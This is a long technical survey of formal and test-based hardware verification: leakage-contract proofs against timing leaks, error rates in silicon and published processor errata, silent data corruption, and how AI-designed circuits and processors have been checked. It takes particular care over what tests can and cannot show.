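Each addition reflects a real difference in timing. Ibex takes 37 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0. Sodor always predicts that a branch will not be taken, and a wrong prediction slows it down. If a branch leads to the very next instruction, the program continues the same way whether or not the branch is taken, but the timing still reveals the result of the comparison.

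The Sodor proof took 33.5 hours with four machines instead of two. The two-machine proofs assume that no interrupts or exceptions occur and that the program uses no privileged instructions. All three cores execute instructions in order, so they lack much of the machinery that Spectre exploits.

*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-copy method to out-of-order processors. Engineers add monitoring code, called shadow logic, that records completed instructions and keeps the two copies in step, and they remove it before synthesis. For BOOM, an open out-of-order core with 136,000 lines of Verilog, the shadow logic took about 240 lines and eight hours of work.

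The researchers completed proofs only for a simple in-order core and for a tiny out-of-order core of their own, which has four instructions and can have four in progress at once. With a defence that delays memory accesses after a branch, the proof for the tiny core took about two and a half hours. The four-machine check gave no answer in seven days, and LeaVe discarded all its guesses and reported "unknown". A different defence, which withholds loaded values from later instructions, passed for sandboxing after 66 minutes, but for constant-time programs the checker found an attack on it in 0.4 seconds. This RTL result supports the distinction that Guarnieri and colleagues drew on paper.

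The method found attacks on BOOM but did not produce a proof. In the sandboxing check, it took two hours to find the first attack, which used a misaligned memory address. Such an address causes an exception, but later instructions can use the loaded secret first, as in Meltdown. After the researchers excluded misaligned addresses, the checker found a similar attack through illegal memory accesses in 8.7 hours. In the constant-time check, it found an attack through branch misprediction in 1.4 hours. With these excluded as well, the searches ran for 24 hours without a result. UPEC, an earlier checker, had not reported the attacks through exceptions because its users have to specify the sources of speculation and its prototype covered only branches.

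Proof time grows exponentially with the number of instructions in progress, and realistic processors allow more than a hundred. Tan and colleagues argue that a small core already has the features that matter for security, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. They found the attacks on a defence called Delay-on-Miss only after enlarging the core to hold eight instructions. The attacks need more than four instructions in progress, so a proof about the smaller version could not have revealed them.

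### Synthesizing a contract from the design

Writing a contract by hand requires detailed knowledge of the processor. If the contract omits a leak, it is unsound, and programs that follow it may reveal secrets. A contract that exposed the operands of every instruction would avoid many omissions, but no program could process a secret under it. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind LeaVe, presents LeaSyn, a tool that searches for a sound contract that exposes as little as possible.

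The LeaSyn paper gives the example of a divider that takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. The user supplies a list of candidate events, such as "the divisor", "whether the divisor is 0" and "whether the divisor is 1". LeaSyn runs many pairs of short programs and builds a contract from the events that best explain which pairs differ in timing. The first contract might contain only "whether the divisor is 0". A bounded model checker then finds a counterexample with the divisors 1 and 5, which take different times although the contract treats them alike. LeaSyn adds this pair to its tests and selects again, now including "whether the divisor is 1". When the model checker finds no more counterexamples, LeaVe attempts a proof for runs of any length.

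LeaSyn produced proved contracts for six versions of the DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex cores, each in less than 48 hours. To measure precision, the researchers took pairs of runs that a contract treats as different and calculated the share that an attacker could actually tell apart. It was at least 99.8% for five cores but only 58% for Ibex with a cache. That cache holds a single line, so it leaks only whether the program accesses the same address twice in a row. The list of candidate events didn't include this one, so the contract had to expose the full address of every load. LeaSyn can only choose events from the list, so a person still has to come up with the right ones.

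### Fuzzing against a contract

Testing can handle larger designs. In *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025) generated random programs, each with two sets of data. Their tool first runs each program with both sets on a model of the ISA and discards the pair if the events exposed by the contract differ between the two runs. It then simulates the remaining pairs on two copies of the processor and counts any difference in running time as a violation. To create further tests, it favors starting from those that made the copies' registers differ in new or rare ways.

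BOOM violated even the weaker contract that exposes loaded values, after a median of 279 tests. Without the priority rule the median was 339, but over 100 runs that difference could be due to chance. On Rocket, a simpler in-order core, runs of up to a million tests found no violation of the constant-time contract. This evidence is limited because Geier and colleagues had left out the multiplication and division instructions, whose variable timing would have produced violations almost at once. Their observer also measured only when a program ended, and could miss differences of a few cycles.

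### Granite

The model checkers described above assume the processor is correct and usually leave out interrupts. Granite, which Lau and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the proof assistant Rocq to prove correctness and the absence of leaks together. The processor is a four-stage pipeline that runs a representative subset of RISC-V and has branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts, and input and output.

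Granite's theorem states that some function computes everything the observer sees from the public inputs and the contract's events. The theorem doesn't specify the function, so designers can choose how many cycles an instruction takes. To prove that such a function exists, the researchers construct one from a second copy of the processor, called the shadow core, which exists only in the proof.

1. The shadow core starts with the real program but with dummy values in its data memory.
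2. It fetches instructions and predicts branches exactly as the real core does.
3. Wherever data could affect timing, it uses the contract's events. It takes the real branch outcome and the real memory address from them. For a multiplication, it uses zeros as operands if the exposed bit says that one of them was 0, and nonzero dummy values otherwise.
4. The researchers prove that the signals that control timing are the same in both cores in every cycle.

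Since the shadow core never receives a secret, the real core's timing can't depend on one. The contract exposes events only for instructions on the correct path. If a transient instruction made the real core's timing depend on a secret, the shadow core would have no event from which to reproduce the effect, and the proof would fail. The proof therefore covers undiscovered Spectre-like leaks, as long as they affect what the observer measures.

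Lau and colleagues also found a mistake in the contract when they couldn't complete the proof with the usual constant-time policy. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address that the program has stored in a special register. If that address depends on a secret, the program's path does too. The contract therefore has to expose what programs write to the registers that configure interrupts. Earlier work that verified constant-time software down to RISC-V instructions had missed this.

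Each component, such as the multiplier with the zero shortcut, has its own contract, and the proof about the whole processor relies only on these contracts. A designer can therefore replace the multiplier without redoing that proof. Adding the branch predictor took less than a day because the predictor is trained only on public information.

Granite also connects the hardware to software. The researchers wrote an analyser that accepts RISC-V machine code only if no secret reaches a branch, an address or a variable-time operand, and proved that any code it accepts is constant-time. They compiled the Salsa20 cipher with ordinary tools and applied the analyser to the output. The result is a single theorem that the timing of signals on the processor's external bus is the same for every key and message.

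Anyone who relies on this theorem no longer has to trust the processor's design, the compiler or even the leakage contract, which is only a step in the proof. They still have to trust the definition of what the observer sees, the models of the memory and the outside world, Rocq itself, and about 200 lines of code that print the circuit as SystemVerilog. An equivalence check that matches every register could extend the result from the RTL to the gates, because it would show that both behave the same in every cycle.

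Granite does not cover power consumption, timing within a clock cycle or attackers with physical access to the chip. Its method depends on a deterministic description of the hardware, and Lau and colleagues don't yet see how to extend it to chips whose parts run on different clocks. The processor runs one thread and can't modify its own program. The proof excludes caches and assumes that memory response time may depend on addresses but not on stored values. The software analysis doesn't cover interrupt handlers, which are common in real systems.

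### The gap to commercial processors

No one has published a proof of this kind for a commercial desktop or server processor. Outsiders can't attempt one because manufacturers keep their RTL secret, and Reineke thinks the designs are probably too complex for even the manufacturers to verify with current methods. He suggests designing processors from the start to satisfy a contract.

One tool, VeloCT, scales to BOOM by proving only which instructions are safe to use with secret operands. It can't distinguish public operands from secret ones, so its list of safe instructions excludes every branch and memory instruction, which almost every useful program needs.

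Manufacturers do publish partial guarantees. Arm and Intel list instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the data they process, if software first sets a mode bit. RISC-V has a similar extension, Zkt, which needs no mode bit. These lists help programmers avoid variable-time instructions, but they don't rule out leaks through speculation. Reineke considers it an open question how to express these guarantees precisely as leakage contracts.

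Researchers can also test finished chips against contracts. The tool Revizor runs pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable under a contract and measures whether the processor behaves differently on them. It has rediscovered known attacks, and an improved version found new leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

### The choice of observer

Every one of these results depends on a decision about what an attacker can measure.

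| Method | What the observer can measure |
|---|---|
| Guarnieri's abstract models | The state of the caches and predictors, and part of the list of unfinished instructions |
| LeaVe and LeaSyn | The cycle in which each instruction completes |
| Contract Shadow Logic | The cycle in which each instruction completes, and the addresses sent to memory |
| Contract-guided fuzzing | When the program ends |
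| Granite | Control signals on the external bus in every cycle |

The choice of observer can affect the result. Guarnieri and colleagues concluded that a defence that delays loads does not support constant-time programs, while Tan and colleagues proved that a similar defence does support them on their small core. The two studies also used different processors, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

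A sceptic can object that leakage contracts only move the point where formal checks stop. The ISA left out timing, which attackers then exploited. The contracts in the table leave out power consumption, so they don't cover an attacker with a power meter. Researchers have since verified Ibex against a contract for power, but that contract also needs a model of what the attacker can measure, and the model will always omit some physical effect.

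The objection is correct, but it applies to every formal check. A contract lets people audit the boundary. Before Spectre, the assumption about what attackers could see usually went unstated. In Granite, the observer is a short definition that a reviewer can read and dispute without studying the processor.

Reviewers should examine the definition of the observer more closely than the list of exposed events, because if the observer is too weak, the proof still succeeds and nothing in the result reveals the mistake. If the list omits something that leaks to the chosen observer, the proof fails and someone has to find out why, as happened with Granite's interrupt registers.

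## How many errors reach silicon and of what kinds

Only chipmakers know how many design errors their finished chips contain. Outsiders rely on surveys of engineers and the lists of known errors that manufacturers publish. Data-centre operators also report chips that calculate wrongly because of manufacturing defects, which are a separate problem.

### What the measures count

A project achieves first-silicon success if its chip can go into production without a respin, which is another round of manufacturing with corrected masks. This measure counts projects, so a chip with one serious error counts the same as a chip with fifty. It also reflects faults in power consumption or analogue circuits, which proofs about logic don't address. An escape, a design error found only after tape-out, doesn't always lead to a respin, because a team can sometimes work around it in firmware.

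AMD defines an erratum as "a deviation from the product's specification". Manufacturers publish errata for chips that customers can buy, so the lists tend to leave out errors corrected earlier, such as the three that Intel removed from the Core i7's execution cluster before mass production. AMD's definition also excludes errors in the specification itself, and leaks like Spectre if the specification doesn't mention timing.

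### The 2026 survey

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, has published surveys of verification engineers with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on conventional chips and 284 on designs for FPGAs, which are chips whose logic can be changed after manufacture.

Among the first group, only 5% reported first-silicon success, compared with 14.4% in 2024. FPGA teams have no masks to correct, so the survey instead counts serious bugs that reach production. According to Siemens, 98% of the FPGA participants who answered reported at least one such bug. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* gives the 2024 figure as 87%.

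If all 320 chip participants answered the question, 5% is 16 people. A random sample of 320 would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 14.4% to 5%. A change in the participants might explain part of it. Processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators make up a large part of the 2026 sample, and their share has grown. But if 2% of these projects succeeded at the first attempt and 20% of all others did, the share of these projects would have to rise from 31% to 83% to produce the whole fall, which would be a very large shift in two years.

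Comparisons with earlier surveys are less reliable. First-silicon success was 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022, but Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the recruitment method changed in 2024. Before then, participants came from industry lists, including the members of Siemens' own training site. A sample provider now recruits people who meet set criteria, and more of them seem to be responsible for whole systems. These people may count a firmware problem as a failed first attempt when a circuit designer would not.

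Siemens' documents give conflicting dates for this change. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a sample drawn from several purchased industry lists, which sounds like the old method. If that description is right, the change came after the 2024 survey and affects the comparison that shows a fall from 14.4% to 5%.

The results are also self-reported, and Siemens, the sponsor, benefits when verification looks inadequate. Wilson ran the 2024 survey, but Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Siemens kept its account team's customer list out of the sample and is open about many of the survey's weaknesses. The fall is large enough that some of it is probably real, but changes in recruitment or project mix may account for part of it, and 5% is not a reliable estimate for the industry.

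### Why projects need respins

Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Participants also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Siemens' public summaries don't give percentages for these causes. In the 2024 survey, logic and functional errors were the leading type of flaw, according to eeNews Europe's *Survey shows continued decline in first time right IC design*.

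Some of the other causes are more visible partly because the survey now lists them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* notes that new categories have appeared over the years as heat, safety and security became concerns. Foster warns that the study does not show that any single factor, such as AI acceleration or security requirements, lowers first-silicon success.

A functional flaw can come from a designer's mistake or from the specification. In the 2022 survey, Foster found that design errors were the leading cause and were becoming more common, but engineers also often complained of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) argues that under-specified behaviour can introduce bugs as easily as implementation mistakes can. A property check is good at finding designers'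 mistakes, but it can expose a gap in the specification only if someone writes a property from another source, as Reid did for Arm's v8-M architecture.

### How many projects use formal methods

The latest public figures on formal methods come from the 2022 survey. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that 35% of chip designs used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal checks, in which the tool generates the properties. The two groups may overlap. Both shares had grown quickly over the previous eight years.

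First-silicon success did not rise over the same period. But designs also became more complex, and teams with the hardest designs have the most reason to use proofs, so this doesn't show that formal methods are ineffective. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without formal methods. *How can formal verification help?*, a Semiconductor Engineering article by an advocate of these methods, says that how adopting them affects finding and avoiding bugs still needs to be measured.

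Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that a product can fail even though its formal properties pass and its software boots in emulation. It says the hardest failures occur at the boundaries between domains such as hardware, firmware and power, where teams' separately verified assumptions meet. The Core i7 error caused by a wrong protocol between two clusters was of this kind.

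### Published processor errata

Errata describe individual errors, so they reveal more about causes than the survey does. The *RemembERR* database collects every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Many of the 2,563 original entries described the same error in the documents for different processors, and merging these duplicates left 1,128 errata.

| Manufacturer | Entries | Different errata | Share with no suggested workaround |
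|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2,057 | 743 | 35.9% |
| AMD | 506 | 385 | 28.1% |

These totals don't show which company makes fewer errors, because companies may differ in how many products they have and how willing they are to publish errata. They also don't show how many errors remained in the chips, because a circuit may still be wrong when a workaround exists, and an erratum without a workaround may disappear in a later revision. Some errors persisted for 11 processor generations.

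Two researchers independently classified each erratum by its triggers, its effects and the conditions in which it occurs, then resolved their disagreements over seven rounds. The most frequent triggers were changes to configuration registers, transitions between power states, and throttling, in which the processor slows down to limit power or heat. About 49% of the errata needed at least two different types of trigger. The effects ranged from wrong register values to machine-check exceptions, which a processor raises to report a hardware error. To find an erratum, a test has to produce all of its triggers together but needs to detect only one of its effects.

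More recent work also describes errors that depend on rare combinations of conditions. *ISAAC* (2025), which proposes a faster way to test processors, reports over 2,600 published Intel and AMD errata. This total is probably close to RemembERR's raw count because it also includes duplicates. In one of its examples, Intel's ADL001, 12th-generation Core processors save the wrong address for a floating-point instruction's data under rare conditions. In another, AMD's erratum 1297, a write that crosses the boundary between two 4-kilobyte blocks of memory may fail to raise a debug exception.

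Some errata are more serious. AMD's erratum 1386 can make Zen 2 processors discard changes to the registers that hold vectors, which are groups of numbers that one instruction processes together. Tavis Ormandy's *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers* describes how to trigger the error reliably by forcing the processor to save these registers repeatedly. AMD fixed the error in August 2022 with a microcode update, which required no new masks.

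### Which errata a formal check could have prevented

RemembERR does not record when each error entered the design or which checks the manufacturer had run, so any estimate of how many errata a formal check could have prevented depends on judgement. For the three examples above, it is easy to write a property that the processor violates.

| Erratum | Property | What could still hide the error |
|---|---|---|
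| Intel ADL001 | The saved address is that of the last data used | Nobody thinks a rarely used value worth checking |
| AMD 1297 | Every write that should raise a debug exception does so | The model leaves out exceptions or writes that cross a boundary |
| AMD 1386 | The saved registers hold their latest values | The error needs more cycles than a bounded check covers |

These properties are obvious only in hindsight. Before tape-out, an engineer would have had to choose them from thousands of possible ones, and a tool would have had to finish the proofs. Either step can fail. Arm's ISA-Formal checks did not cover how processors take exceptions, and the commercial properties that Ding and colleagues collected remained unresolved.

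In principle, errata with several triggers are good candidates for proof, because a model checker tries every combination that its model allows. But the model has to include all the triggers, and transitions between power states involve firmware, clocks and voltages as well as RTL. A proof about one block has to rely on assumptions about how the others behave. The most frequent triggers in RemembERR are therefore among the hardest to cover.

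Errors that equivalence checking could have prevented, such as a wrong gate in the netlist, are probably a small share of the errata, since teams already run this check routinely. A faulty block reused in a new processor passes a comparison with the old block, which may help explain how some errors lasted for 11 generations.

### Defective chips

A formal proof is about the design, which every chip of the same revision shares. A manufacturing defect makes one chip differ from that design, so no such proof can reveal it. *SiliFuzz* (2021) calls errors in the design "logic bugs" and defects in individual chips "electrical defects". An electrical defect often affects only one of a chip's cores. Google engineers named such unreliable cores "mercurial".

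The most dangerous defects cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but returns a wrong result. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating the problem in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports hundreds of affected processors. The errors were repeatable, unlike the random bit flips from radiation that engineers had usually blamed for such corruption.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 per million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the factory's tests miss, including some that develop during use. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms, without a clear improvement in newer generations. Mitra and colleagues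 consider these numbers a lower bound because their tests don't find every defective chip.

In tests of processors known to corrupt data, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days per chip. A cluster of 10,000 processors would contain about ten such chips. If each made errors at the median rate, the cluster would produce a wrong output about every five days. Google added checks to thousands of training runs and found a similar rate, 916,000, in AI accelerators known to be defective.

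Factories have little time to find these defects, since testing each chip for more than several minutes is usually considered impractical. On one widely used Google platform, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Tests during service found another 29%, and analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%. Checks built into critical software services caught the remaining 10%.

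SiliFuzz generates test programs with software simulators and compares the results from cores on many machines. A core whose result differs from the others is probably defective. If the design is wrong, all the cores may produce the same wrong result, much as every faulty Pentium passed a self-test whose expected checksum came from the faulty table. A team needs the specification to find such an error. *ITHICA* (2026) proposes another way to detect defects, by checking instructions within a program's own thread.

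Design errors can be hard to tell from defects. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing the ones that look most informative. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of these chips. Mitra and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that manufacturers often can't run Google's full workloads and that some of the chips may have design bugs instead of defects. A rare design error that appears only at certain voltages and temperatures can look like a fault in a single chip until someone reproduces it on another.

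## How chips designed by AI have been checked so far

A SAT solver or a design-rule check gives the same result whether a person or a program designed the circuit. These checks need a trustworthy reference, and whether one exists depends on the task given to the AI system.

| Task | Reference that exists beforehand | Check that applies in full |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a circuit whose function is fixed | The original circuit, or a formula such as S = A + B | Equivalence checking |
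| Arrange a layout | The netlist and the factory's rules | DRC and LVS, with timing analysis for speed |
| Write RTL from a description | A text and, for a processor, its ISA | None, until someone turns the description into properties or a model |

### Circuits whose function is fixed

An adder can combine its carries in many arrangements, some smaller or faster than others, and a machine-learning program can search for good ones. Even if the resulting design looks strange, an equivalence checker can determine whether it matches `assign sum = a + b` for every input.

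AlphaEvolve, a Google system, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best in automatic tests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, removing unnecessary bits. Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU, its own AI processor, and its designers confirmed that the change was correct. The synthesis tools made the same simplification on their own, so the practical gain was small.

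Google DeepMind requires circuit changes proposed by AI to pass "robust verification methods" but doesn't name them. When a change removes bits from a circuit, an ordinary equivalence check is enough if those bits make no difference for any input. If they make no difference only because the neighbouring circuits never send certain values, the check needs a constraint that excludes those values, and someone then has to prove that they are never sent.

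AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs by May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of the system's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. Engineers can't easily review a counterintuitive circuit by reading it, so a proof is more valuable. Dean doesn't mention which checks this circuit passed.

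Larger rewrites are harder to compare with the original. The benchmark *CktEvo* (2026) has language models improve the RTL of whole projects. On an audio design, DeepSeek-v3 reduced the delay from 1.79 to 1.60 nanoseconds without changing the area. In other designs, the models removed pipeline registers or merged several state flags into one encoded register. A checker that needs a one-to-one match between registers can't compare these versions with the originals. A sequential check can, but it may have to allow for outputs that arrive a cycle earlier.

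The models also replaced Verilog's blocking assignments with non-blocking ones. *CktEvo* describes this change as functionally equivalent, but that is true only in some contexts. After `b = a; c = b;`, c holds the value of a, whereas after `b <= a; c <= b;`, it holds the previous value of b. Each rewrite therefore needs its own equivalence check.

### Layouts

Google's AlphaChip places the large components of a chip block, such as memories, on a grid one at a time. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that it first trains on blocks from earlier chips.

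*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), written by three of AlphaChip's developers, lists the AlphaChip layouts that Google has taped out: 10 in the TPU v5e in 2020, 15 in the v5p in 2021 and 25 in the Trillium in 2022. Google's Axion processor uses another seven. The Decoder reports that the wires were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts on the v5e and 6.2% shorter on Trillium. These are the best-documented cases of AI design work in manufactured chips. But AlphaChip handled only a limited set of blocks and people still did most of the work, according to *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* (Tom's Hardware).

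AlphaChip chooses where components go but doesn't change what the circuit computes, so DRC and LVS apply to its layouts as they do to any others. A poor arrangement makes the wires long or crowded, which shows up in timing analysis or as failed routing.

The long dispute about AlphaChip has been about the quality of its layouts. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that human experts still produced better layouts than the latest AlphaChip. So did simulated annealing, an older method that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Goldie and colleagues had objected that an earlier version of the study skipped AlphaChip's pre-training and used too little computing power. Cheng and colleagues repeated the tests with Google's pre-trained model and longer training, and reached the same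 conclusion. The dispute doesn't affect the formal checks, since a layout can pass DRC and LVS and still be worse than another layout.

### A processor from 219 words

No tool can compare a circuit with an English description, so an AI system that writes RTL from such a description also needs a reference in another form. A good reference often exists for processors.

Design Conductor, from the startup Verkor, is a system of language-model agents that operate ordinary chip-design tools. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (*Design Conductor*, 2026) gave it 219 words of requirements for a RISC-V processor with a five-stage pipeline, basic 32-bit instructions and multiplication. They also gave it the ISA manual and Spike, the RISC-V simulator. Within 12 hours, it produced several versions of the processor, called VerCore, each with a finished layout. The fastest met its timing limits at 1.48 GHz, short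 of the required 1.6 GHz.

The system began with a written design proposal and reviewed it by tracing example instructions through the pipeline. The proposed design clears the lowest bit of computed jump addresses, a step that several processors on YosysHQ's bug list had missed. The system then wrote the modules, each with its own tests, and ran complete programs on both VerCore and Spike to compare their register and memory operations. The programs included the MD5 hash function and CoreMark, a standard benchmark.

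In one of these comparisons, VerCore wrote to register x5 when it should have written to x2. Design Conductor traced the mistake to a jump. The pipeline had already fetched the instruction after the jump, and executed it instead of discarding it.

Krishna and colleagues report no formal check of what VerCore computes. They mention neither property proofs nor an equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist, and they give no DRC or LVS result for a layout they call ready for tape-out. The comparison with Spike is a test, so it covers only the instruction sequences in the programs. MD5 and CoreMark might never trigger an error like the forwarding bug that Arm found with ISA-Formal.

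Suitable formal checks were available. The free riscv-formal project has properties for every basic instruction. SemiWiki (2025) reports that the company LUBIS EDA checked another pipelined RISC-V core against properties for the same basic instruction set and found bugs that simulation had missed, some on the first day. The proof about the CHERIoT-Ibex processor goes further. Peter Sewell of the University of Cambridge says in Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* that full verification of such designs is viable "with reasonable effort".

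Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Kundu wrote about it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Its layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. Because the kit's rules are predicted rather than taken from a particular factory, engineers would have to redo the layout for a real process and repeat DRC and LVS.

### What the requirements left out

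One line of the requirements limited VerCore to an average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without this line, Design Conductor sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and at passing results between instructions. The comparison with Spike could not reveal the slowdown, because Spike predicts values rather than cycles. With the line, the system added a cycle counter to its tests to check that the processor met the target. Krishna and colleagues conclude that requirements must be tight and measurable, and that experienced architects still need to guide the system.

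The requirements also don't mention interrupts or exceptions, although the paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable" and Linux depends on both. Running a program that never causes an exception doesn't test whether the processor handles exceptions correctly. The requirements don't mention what the processor's timing may reveal either.

### Conductor 2.0

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presented a new version built on language models from April 2026. Its largest project, VerTQ, took 80 hours. VerTQ is an accelerator for TurboQuant, Google's method of compressing the data that a language model keeps about the text it has processed. The team described only the general concept and supplied existing software for TurboQuant, and Conductor wrote the detailed specification.

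| Design | Reference | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| VerTQ | Software written in Python | Tests of each module; a simulation of all 36 layers of a language model with a short text |
| Encryption core for the AES standard | A Python cryptography library | Official test vectors and about 100,000 random ones |
| Adder for 32-bit floating-point numbers | A model based on the Python library NumPy | 918,000 vectors, some random and some corner cases |
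| Network switch that can add up numbers in passing packets | Testbenches that Conductor wrote or extended | About 23,000 packets |

Krishna and colleagues again report no formal check. VerTQ was hard to test because its hardware rounds some numbers more coarsely than the software does. Small differences between the hardware and software results were therefore normal, but a design error could also cause them, so Conductor had to trace each one to its cause. It found one design error, in a unit that computes exponentials. The unit's polynomial for negative exponents was too inaccurate in some situations, and Conductor replaced it with a fifth-degree one.

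A unit like this, with a single operand, is small enough to test completely. A 16-bit operand has 65,536 possible values. A 32-bit operand has 2^32, which a thousand processors could simulate in under four hours at the speed Pouarz and Agrawal reported. If every result were within a set distance of the exact exponential, the test would amount to a proof, though an engineer would still have to decide how much error the accelerator can tolerate.

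### What 918,000 vectors can find

The floating-point adder has two 32-bit operands, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, and 918,000 is about one in 20 trillion of them. If the adder had a fault as rare as the Pentium's (one in 9 billion pairs) and all the vectors were random, the chance of hitting it at least once would be

1 − (1 − 1.14 × 10^−10)^918,000 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 0.01%.

Testing corner cases can greatly increase the chance of finding a fault. Coe estimated that the Pentium failed about once in 200,000 divisions when the divisor was just below 3. If the adder had failed that often in some region, and a tenth of the test vectors had targeted that region, the chance of finding the fault would have been about 37%. If all of them had targeted it, the chance would have been 99%. But someone has to guess the right region. Conductor sensibly chose cases known to cause trouble in floating-point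 units, but these could still miss a fault peculiar to its own 11-stage design.

The whole adder project took about nine hours, and Conductor spent most of its effort on tests. Pouarz and Agrawal's proof for an adder whose operands were twice as long took about five hours. A similar proof would need a suitable checker and a C model of the adder, but it would cover every pair of operands.

Random tests were much more likely to find errors in the encryption core. AES passes each block of data through 160 lookup tables with 256 entries each, and scrambles the data so thoroughly that all entries are about equally likely to be used. In 100,000 random tests, each entry of each table would be used about 390 times, so a single wrong entry would almost certainly show. In the Pentium, a division could reach a wrong entry only after a rare sequence of steps. The number of random tests therefore says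 little about how well a circuit has been checked unless we also know how the circuit spreads its inputs.

The encryption tests also depended on choosing the right reference. The team had asked for CTR mode, which encrypts a running counter and combines the result with the message. Conductor's reference used ECB mode, which encrypts each block of data directly. That reference is suitable if the counter is outside the core, but then the counter needs a separate test.

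Krishna and colleagues describe human review as the main bottleneck. Faster design makes that bottleneck worse. A proof could replace part of the review if people still examine the proof's reference and assumptions.

### Other processors built with agents

Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, built simple RISC-V processors with a publicly available language model on one workstation. Four runs took a total of 2 hours and 34 minutes and cost $9.80 in model time. Hsu compared the behaviour of the first processor, which completed one instruction per cycle, with a trace based on the ISA. The later processors had a five-stage pipeline, and their completed instructions had to match the first processor's. Each design passed all 40 standard tests at every stage, including a simulation of the gates after routing.

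Two of the layouts, for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, also passed DRC. DRC checks every shape in a layout, whereas the 40 tests cover only a sample of what the processor can do. Using the simple processor as a reference is also risky, because if the agent misread an instruction in a way that the tests don't reveal, it could build the same mistake into both designs.

In October 2026, Itoh and Kadomoto described a more ambitious processor in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*. They supervised agents that gradually turned a simple core into one that handles up to three instructions at a time and can run them out of order. It runs on an FPGA at 130 MHz and scores 12% higher on CoreMark per MHz than the best published core in their comparison.

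The agents checked the code for common mistakes, ran directed tests of arithmetic, memory and branches, and compared every completed instruction with a Python model of the ISA. These steps are tests rather than proofs. Running the core on the FPGA then revealed a problem that none of them was designed to find. A new version of the core was faster than the old one over 10 benchmark iterations, but took 10% more cycles over 8,000 iterations.

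The slowdown began at iteration 238 of the benchmark, after about 40 million cycles at roughly 180,000 cycles per iteration. The core had a predictor that determined whether a read from memory should wait for earlier writes. Once a predictor entry made a read wait, the read could no longer cause the kind of conflict that would have updated the entry, so the processor stayed in the slower state. Its results were still correct, so the comparison with the Python model showed no mismatch. A model checker might have reached that state much sooner, because it isn't limited to the benchmark's instructions, but only if someone had written a property about the predictor.

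Unlike these projects, Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models, included a formal step. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified Redwood in less than two weeks from a specification written by two human architects. According to ifeng's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), the AI system also wrote the tests and the formal verification. The company checked the design with commercial tools, its own formal engine and runs on an FPGA. It reports coverage above 95% for every block and no hardware bugs.

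Coverage measures how much of the code and how many of the planned situations the tests reached, not whether the results were right. The formal checks could be stronger evidence, depending on their properties and assumptions, but outsiders can't easily repeat proofs that rely on a private engine. Redwood, which Peddie (2026) calls "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, runs on an FPGA, and its performance figures for Samsung's 8-nanometre process are estimates.

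A processor with an entirely new architecture poses a further problem, because someone has to write the reference as well as the processor. VerCore's designers could use Spike as a reference, which many other people had already tested. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite, a design by AI agents, did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple in-order core in tests before manufacture, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 workloads without AI tuning.

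### Manufactured chips

Apart from Google's TPUs and Axion, few manufactured chips are publicly known to include a contribution from AI. Itoh and Kadomoto mention ChatCPU, a language-model platform from 2024 whose developers reported taping out a RISC-V processor.

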